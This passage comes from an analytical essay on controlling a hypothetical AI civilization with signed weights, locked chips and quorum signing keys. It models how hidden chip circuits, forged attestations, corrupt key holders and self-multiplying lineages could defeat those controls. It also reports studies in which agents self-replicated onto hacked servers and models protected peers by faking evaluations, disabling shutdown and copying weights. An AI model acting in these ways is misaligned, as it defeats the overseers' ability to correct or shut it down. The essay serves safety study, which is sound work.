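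Loyalty is also a poor defense against reprogramming. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman said that AIs that refuse illegal orders are no good if they will not defend themselves against illegal reprogramming. Chips that reject unsigned weights would provide part of that defense. Shulman also wanted a large supermajority from different factions to approve the motives of powerful AIs. A signing key that works only when a large share of its holders agree could enforce this requirement, as long as the holders represented those factions.

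The joint monitoring teams would gain most from remote attestation. Each lineage can inspect open source code, but that doesn't confirm that a computer in the rival's territory is running it. A signed report could show that the published program was running with an unaltered copy of each side's monitor. But the host state would own the building, and TEE.fail showed that someone with physical access to the hardware can forge such reports. The host could also feed false images to the cameras or cut the power. The visitors would therefore need to help build and guard the enclosure, and their governments would have to treat any loss of contact as an alarm.

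Signing the master version does not detect or remove a hidden trigger in it. The chips would even protect the disloyal model from anyone who tried to replace it without the signing key. The tests and internal examinations therefore have to come before the signature, and the key holders need a way to withdraw the signature later.

Cybersecurity is Finnveden and colleagues' main uncertainty about how much control a dominant institution would need, because a centralized world might be open to worldwide hacks that a decentralized one would survive. Bostrom and Shulman add that an attacker who replaced a population of digital minds could take over its economy with the hardware intact, which makes such an attack more tempting. Signed weights would block attacks that simply substitute an altered file, but a flaw in a shared key or shared checking software could expose every machine at once.

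Loyal copies guarding the machines would in turn make the hardware safer, since people or AIs with physical access are the hardest attackers to keep out. But if those copies become disloyal, they can attack the checks meant to limit the damage.

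## A civilization of AIs that makes its own chips and holds its own keys

Loyal copies and locked hardware can protect each other, but this is hardest to secure when the same population of AIs supplies both. Suppose a civilization of AIs runs a trillion accelerator chips, each large enough for one instance. A chip loads only weights on a signed list, and changing the list takes signatures from 8 of 15 key holders. Ten factories each make 10 billion chips a year, and a chip lasts ten years. AI instances design and build the chips, inspect samples of them, and hold the signing keys.

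The civilization is hypothetical and its probabilities are illustrative. The reasoning about it is original, except for the ideas credited to named works.

### One deviant instance

An instance can turn against the rule while its weights stay the same, because its memories also affect its behavior. If each instance has a one in a billion chance of this per day, about a thousand in a population of a trillion turn every day. The chips do not detect them because the hashes of their weights still match. Only monitoring and regular resets can deal with them.

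The locks do limit what such an instance can achieve alone. It can't copy its own weight file if the loader keeps the file out of its reach, and an altered version would fail the hash check on every chip. It could attack chips one at a time, but its neighbors would be loyal and would probably report it. The guarantee is therefore very useful against a lone deviant, even one that nobody catches.

The main exception is a flaw in the checking program, which one instance could exploit on every chip. Loyal instances would outnumber hostile ones by about a billion to one, so they would have a good chance of finding the flaw first. But copies of one version may all overlook the same flaw.

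### One breach a year

If someone has a one in a trillion chance per year of bypassing the check on any given chip, a civilization with a trillion chips would have about one breach a year. *AGI and Lock-in* considers institutions that last millions of years, and in a million years this civilization would have about a million breaches.

The damage from a breach depends on how long it goes unnoticed. If one altered copy gets loose and the number of copies doubles every month, it grows as follows:

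| Months without detection | Altered copies |
|---|---|
| 12 | 4,096 |
| 24 | about 17 million |
| 36 | about 69 billion |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion |

Growth like this requires hardware that will run the altered version. A method like the Bliss attack, which takes physical work on each machine, would confine the copy to a single chip. The table applies if the copies can repeat the bypass on other chips using only software, or if they find enough hardware outside the scheme.

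A growing lineage is easier to find than a single copy. Suppose auditors have a 1% chance of checking any given copy each month. One copy that never multiplied would go undetected for about eight years on average. A lineage that doubled every month would reach 256 copies by the ninth audit, and the auditors would have had 511 chances to find one of them. The chance of missing every time is 0.99^511, or about 0.6%. After finding one copy, the auditors would still have to find the others, because any copy left running could start the growth again.

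This calculation assumes that each check succeeds or fails independently. If the altered copies run on chips that report a false hash, all 511 checks fail together.

With one breach a year, the civilization can keep the total risk of a runaway lineage below 1% over a million years only if each breach has less than a 1 in 100 million chance of escaping control. Halving the share of breaches that escape detection reduces the total risk as much as halving the number of breaches, and detection may be easier to improve than prevention on chips already in use.

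### A group that controls one factory

Instances that control a factory could bypass the signature check by adding a hidden circuit that accepts a second signing key, which only they hold. If they put the circuit in every chip the factory makes, their altered version could eventually run on 10% of the civilization's hardware. But inspectors would then have a chance of finding the circuit by examining just one of those chips.

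A careful group would alter fewer chips. Suppose it alters 10,000 of the 10 billion it makes in a year, or one in a million. If inspectors take 300 chips at random, the chance that they pick an altered one is about 0.03%. To raise that to 95%, they would have to destroy about 3 million chips a year from this factory alone.

The group could then run 10,000 altered copies in a population of a trillion. Chips from the other nine factories would reject those copies, so the group could add more only as fast as it made altered chips. The guarantee would keep the group's share of the hardware very small, even though it had not prevented the breach.

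Confinement does much worse than exclusion here, because a single altered chip could leak the master version. The group could fine-tune the leaked weights in secret and wait for a chance to run the result elsewhere. It could also keep copies of the chips' identity keys and use them to forge attestations.

The result also depends on the ten factories being separate in practice. If they all use design software or manufacturing equipment from one supplier, instances at that supplier could alter chips from every factory.

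### Fifteen key holders and one shared flaw

Eight key holders can authorize any weights on every chip, without altering any hardware. Suppose that each of the 15 has an independent 1% chance of being corrupt. The chance that at least eight are corrupt is

P = Σ C(15, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(15 − k), for k from 8 to 15

where C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* holders from 15. The result is about 6 in 10 trillion.

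Now suppose that all 15 are copies of one version, and that this version has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw that corrupts every copy. This flaw raises the risk to about 1 in 10,000, roughly 165 million times the earlier figure. Requiring all 15 signatures would not reduce it.

Drawing the key holders from several versions helps. In the following table, each holder still has a 1% chance of being corrupt individually, and in the first three rows each version also has its own 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw that corrupts all its copies:

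| Key holders | Chance that at least 8 are corrupt |
|---|---|
| 15 copies of one version | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 5 copies of each of 3 independent versions | about 1 in 16 million |
| 3 copies of each of 5 independent versions | about 1 in 2.6 billion |
| 15 fully independent holders | about 1 in 1.7 trillion |

Different versions may not be independent, even if different developers made them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions whose answers were already known. The correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean their errors always rose and fell together. The paper suggests overlapping training data and similar fine-tuning as possible causes.

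*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong. Agreement was higher between models that shared a developer or an architecture, and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. One pair from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

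These studies measured mistakes, not disloyalty, and a model can make a wrong forecast without being willing to misuse a key. But whatever causes models to share mistakes could also cause them to share values. If there is even a one in a million chance that every version has inherited the same corrupting flaw, the probabilities in the last three rows of the table all rise to at least one in a million, and adding more key holders from the same background would not lower them.

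*AGI and Lock-in* describes the same limit for stored data. Extra copies protect against independent errors, but a meteor that hits a computer destroys every copy inside it, however the data is arranged. The paper adds that such large events are usually noticeable. A flaw shared by key holders could be harder to notice, because the inspectors might share it too.

If eight of the 15 holders defect, the chips will enforce their decision. The eight could authorize their own version and remove everyone else's, so other instances could not restart. A waiting period would give the rest time to react, but they would also need the power to cancel the change. If any five holders could cancel it, a hostile group would need 11 holders to force a change through. But five corrupt holders could then block every repair. If the holders are independent, the chance of having at least five corrupt ones is about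 1 in 3.6 million, far higher than the risk of a hostile group of eight.

### A majority that no longer wants the rule

Suppose 60% of the instances decide to abandon the rule, including those that run six of the factories. If they hold eight keys, they can change the list at once. Otherwise, they can make chips that load any weights. The six factories can produce 60 billion chips a year, so these unlocked chips would make up 30% of the civilization's hardware after five years and 60% after ten. If the total number of chips were doubling every year instead, the unlocked ones would reach 30% after one year.

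Locks on existing chips can therefore only delay a majority. The delay may still be useful, because the majority might change its mind or the minority might negotiate. But the delay is shorter if the civilization grows faster.

A rule can also lose its support gradually. Suppose ten factions of equal size have agreed not to multiply, and one finds a way to double its population every year. It will have 47% of all instances after three years and 64% after four. The other factions have to stop it early or start multiplying too, and each one that starts multiplying makes the factions that still keep the rule lose their share faster.

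Who controls the police may matter more than how many residents support the rule on which copies may run. Shulman notes that copies of a single saved mind could staff an entire army, bureaucracy and police force, with perhaps one copy for every other resident. These copies could enforce a liberal constitution or create a permanent totalitarian state. If one lineage held all these posts, it could abandon the rule while most of the population still wanted it.

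### Evidence from AI agents that copied or protected models

These dangers matter more if AIs would copy themselves or cover for other AIs that did. Researchers have tested for both behaviors, mostly in simplified settings.

In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues. The five leading models they tested did not pose a credible threat of self-replication, but could complete many of the steps. Air, Volkov and colleagues then tested the whole process in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). They told agents to break into deliberately vulnerable test servers and install a working copy of a model there. Excluding refusals, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) succeeded in 6% of attempts and Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in 81%. The Claude agents installed another developer's model because they had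 no access to their own weights.

Air and colleagues also tested open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. The best of these copied itself in 33% of attempts. In one run, the copies then installed further copies by themselves, spreading from a server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a program that spread through a test network and ran its language model on the machines it had taken over. The program didn't need a commercial AI service, so no company could have stopped it by closing an account.

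Smaller models may soon be able to do something similar on household devices. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) estimated in October that this was months away and that the number of copies would take days to double. At one doubling every three days, the 40 doublings in the hypothetical would take four months instead of 40, though a real lineage would run out of vulnerable devices long before it reached a trillion copies.

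In *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune that a larger open-weight model, GLM-5.2, had reached all eight machines on a simulated network in four of five trials. The smaller models could not complete the sequence. Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected that the researchers had told the programs to spread and had left the target machines without passwords. This fairly criticizes the test as evidence about real networks or about what models would do without such instructions. It is less relevant to the hypothetical, because AIs capable of running a chip factory could certainly copy a file.

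Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, studied models that had not been told to replicate. They gave agents realistic jobs, such as keeping an online service fast as demand rose, and let them start more copies. More than half of the 21 models showed a marked tendency to make too many. In ten trials of the job with rising demand, Qwen 2.5 72B created 66 copies and exceeded the necessary number every time, while Claude Sonnet 4 created 20 and never exceeded it. Excess copying can therefore start as poor judgment, without any wish to spread. The tendency varied widely between models, and every instance would share the habits of the master version, so the choice of that version would matter a great deal.

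Models have also protected one another. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) describes tests in which eight models were told about their past dealings with another model that faced shutdown. Nobody asked them to protect it, but all eight did in some tests. Their methods included false evaluations, disabling the shutdown process and copying the other model's weights to a different server. They protected cooperative models more often, in up to 99% of cases.

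A replication, *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, confirmed the direction of the effect in five models but not its size. It also found that models protected human employees from dismissal about as much as they protected AIs from shutdown, so the behavior does not seem to be loyalty to AIs in particular.

This matters for the inspectors in the hypothetical, who would have to report other instances and sometimes cause their deletion. If leniency extends to humans as well as AIs, an inspector from a rival lineage might also be lenient. Since models protected cooperative partners more, rotating the inspectors or resetting them between visits might reduce the leniency. But a civilization that could choose and test its master version for thousands of years might remove the tendency, so present models are weak evidence of what its inspectors would do.

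These experiments show why a society might want chips that reject unsigned weights, but none of them used such chips, so they do not show whether the chips would work.

### Hurwicz and the regress of guardians

Someone has to watch the inspectors, but if every watcher needs another watcher, enforcement seems to require an infinite number of them. The economist Leonid Hurwicz took up this problem in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007).

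Hurwicz treats breaking a rule as another move a player can choose. Enforcement succeeds if the illegal moves are less attractive than the legal ones, and Hurwicz argues that a finite number of guardians can achieve this in several ways.

A physical device can replace a guard. Hurwicz mentions spikes that slash the tires of drivers who leave a parking lot by the wrong exit, but considers such devices perhaps the least important answer to the question of who guards the guardians. Chips that reject unsigned weights are devices of this kind. The spikes work because the drivers don't install them. In the hypothetical civilization, the AI instances make the chips that restrict them.

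Hurwicz puts more weight on "intervenors", people whose ethics rule out corruption and who have the power to discipline others. They may be rare among humans, but a civilization of AIs could copy one reliable intervenor into every important post. If the tests had missed a flaw in that mind, though, every copy would share it.

Elections offer another way out of the regress. Voters can remove a supervisor who tolerates corrupt guards, so the people at the bottom of the hierarchy also oversee the top. Among AIs, however, the rule on copying determines who can vote. If each instance has a vote, a faction that makes a billion extra copies gains a billion votes and can use them to abolish the rule. Giving each lineage a fixed number of votes avoids this, but someone must then decide when an altered copy counts as a new lineage.

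Guardians can also watch one another in a circle. In Hurwicz's example, guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3. A guard could get away with theft only if all three were corrupt. If each has an independent 1% chance of being corrupt, the chance that all three are is 1 in 1,000,000. For three copies that share the flaw from the key-holder example, it is about 1 in 10,000, and a larger circle would not lower it.

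Finally, self-interest can make guardians honest. Hurwicz describes officials who took bribes and gave their supervisors a share, until higher officials advanced their own careers by catching them in a sting operation. This works only if guardians benefit from exposing one another. The members of a superorganism share the same aims, which makes them loyal to one another but also weaker checks on one another, because none of them gains by exposing another. Rival lineages would still have a motive to expose violations, but they would also have more reasons to fight.

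Hurwicz is right that the regress can end, but each of these endings depends on some guardians staying honest when others do not. That is least likely if all the guardians are copies of one master version. Hurwicz also accepts that some rules can't be enforced in some societies, because enforcement depends on what people want, and gives Prohibition in the United States as a possible example. The rule on copying would also become unenforceable once most of the civilization opposed it.

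### The best case for the locks

Most failures in a civilization of AIs would probably begin with a few instances, or with no hostile intent at all, so locks could still help. A critic might say that loyal AIs don't need locks and disloyal ones can remove them, but this would be true only if the whole population were always loyal or always disloyal.

The locks are most reliable against accidents, because nobody is trying to defeat them. An instance might restore a damaged backup, put an experimental version into ordinary use, or start too many copies, as some agents did in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. A simple comparison of hashes stops the first two, and a limit on copies stops the third. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that error correction, testing and supervision could make self-spreading bugs very unlikely and reveal any that did arise. A hash check at every start would help to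 prevent and detect such bugs.

The locks increase the number of instances that must cooperate in a deliberate attack. One instance with access to the weights could start an altered lineage if there were no locks, but with them a conspirator among the key holders has to recruit seven others. If each of the seven independently has a 50% chance of reporting the approach, the chance that none of them does is 1 in 128. This protection disappears if the conspirators are copies with the same flaw, because each can predict what the others would decide and they may not need to talk.

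Attacks on the signing keys and chips also leave evidence. If the key holders sign separately, an unauthorized version on the approved list carries the signatures of those who approved it. An altered chip can still be inspected. This evidence may come too late to prevent the breach, but if the other factions still control enough of the hardware, they can use it to exclude those signers from the next quorum and replace chips from the factory responsible.

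The best reason to build the locks may be that they let factions that distrust one another make a binding agreement. Shulman warns that unrestrained competition among emulations could force them to accept changes that raise productivity but risk insanity or altered values. Three factions might all want to avoid this, yet each might multiply and modify its members because it expects the others to do so. If every chip contains a guard processor from each faction, and the list needs all three signatures, no faction can secretly authorize a more competitive version. Each gives up the ability to cheat in exchange for no longer having to prepare for cheating by the others. If the factions share one master version, they may also share a flaw, but even imperfect locks help if they make cheating slow or visible enough for the others to respond.

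### Keeping or destroying the power to amend

A civilization is unlikely to find every fault in its master version before signing it, so someone must be able to authorize a repaired version. But whoever can do that can also authorize a hostile one. Destroying the signing keys removes this danger but makes any remaining error permanent, whether in the weights, the checking program or the signature algorithm.

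*AGI and Lock-in* argues that a very stable institution with badly chosen and inflexible values could threaten humanity's whole future, but also that humane values and liberal democracy may need some of the same stability to survive.

Keeping the keys adds some risk of takeover every year, while destroying them carries a one-time risk of making a fault permanent. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that a corrupt quorum uses the keys to take over. The total risk is about 1% after a century and 63% after 10,000 years, and after a million years a takeover is almost certain. Suppose also that the current master version has a 1% chance of containing a catastrophic fault that only a later update could fix. If both outcomes are equally bad, the takeover risk from keeping the keys for a century is about as serious as the risk of a permanent fault from destroying them today.

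This comparison favors keeping the keys while a version is new and its faults are still being discovered. The case for destroying them grows stronger the longer the version goes without needing repairs. However, a fault may appear only when circumstances change, so a long period without repairs does not prove that the version is sound.

Limits on amendments can reduce the danger, but each has a drawback. Higher quorums and waiting periods hinder honest repairs as well as takeovers. If the chips accepted only removals from the list, a corrupt quorum could not add a hostile version, but an honest quorum could not add a repaired one either. A corrupt quorum could also still stop the civilization by removing every version.

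Fresh copies of the original version could also judge amendments, as they judge unclear cases in *AGI and Lock-in*, and reject any that conflicted with the civilization's original aims. This would help if the original was sound and the key holders had since changed, but copies of a faulty original might see nothing wrong with the fault and reject an amendment that would fix it.

Destroying the keys also wouldn't guarantee that the rule stays the same, because the civilization replaces all its chips every ten years, and the new ones could contain a different public key or leave out the check. The power to amend the rule would pass from 15 key holders, who need a quorum, to the chip designers and factories, who may have no such requirement. To prevent that, the civilization would need inspectors who reject any chip with a different key, and those inspectors would then decide whether the rule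 could change.
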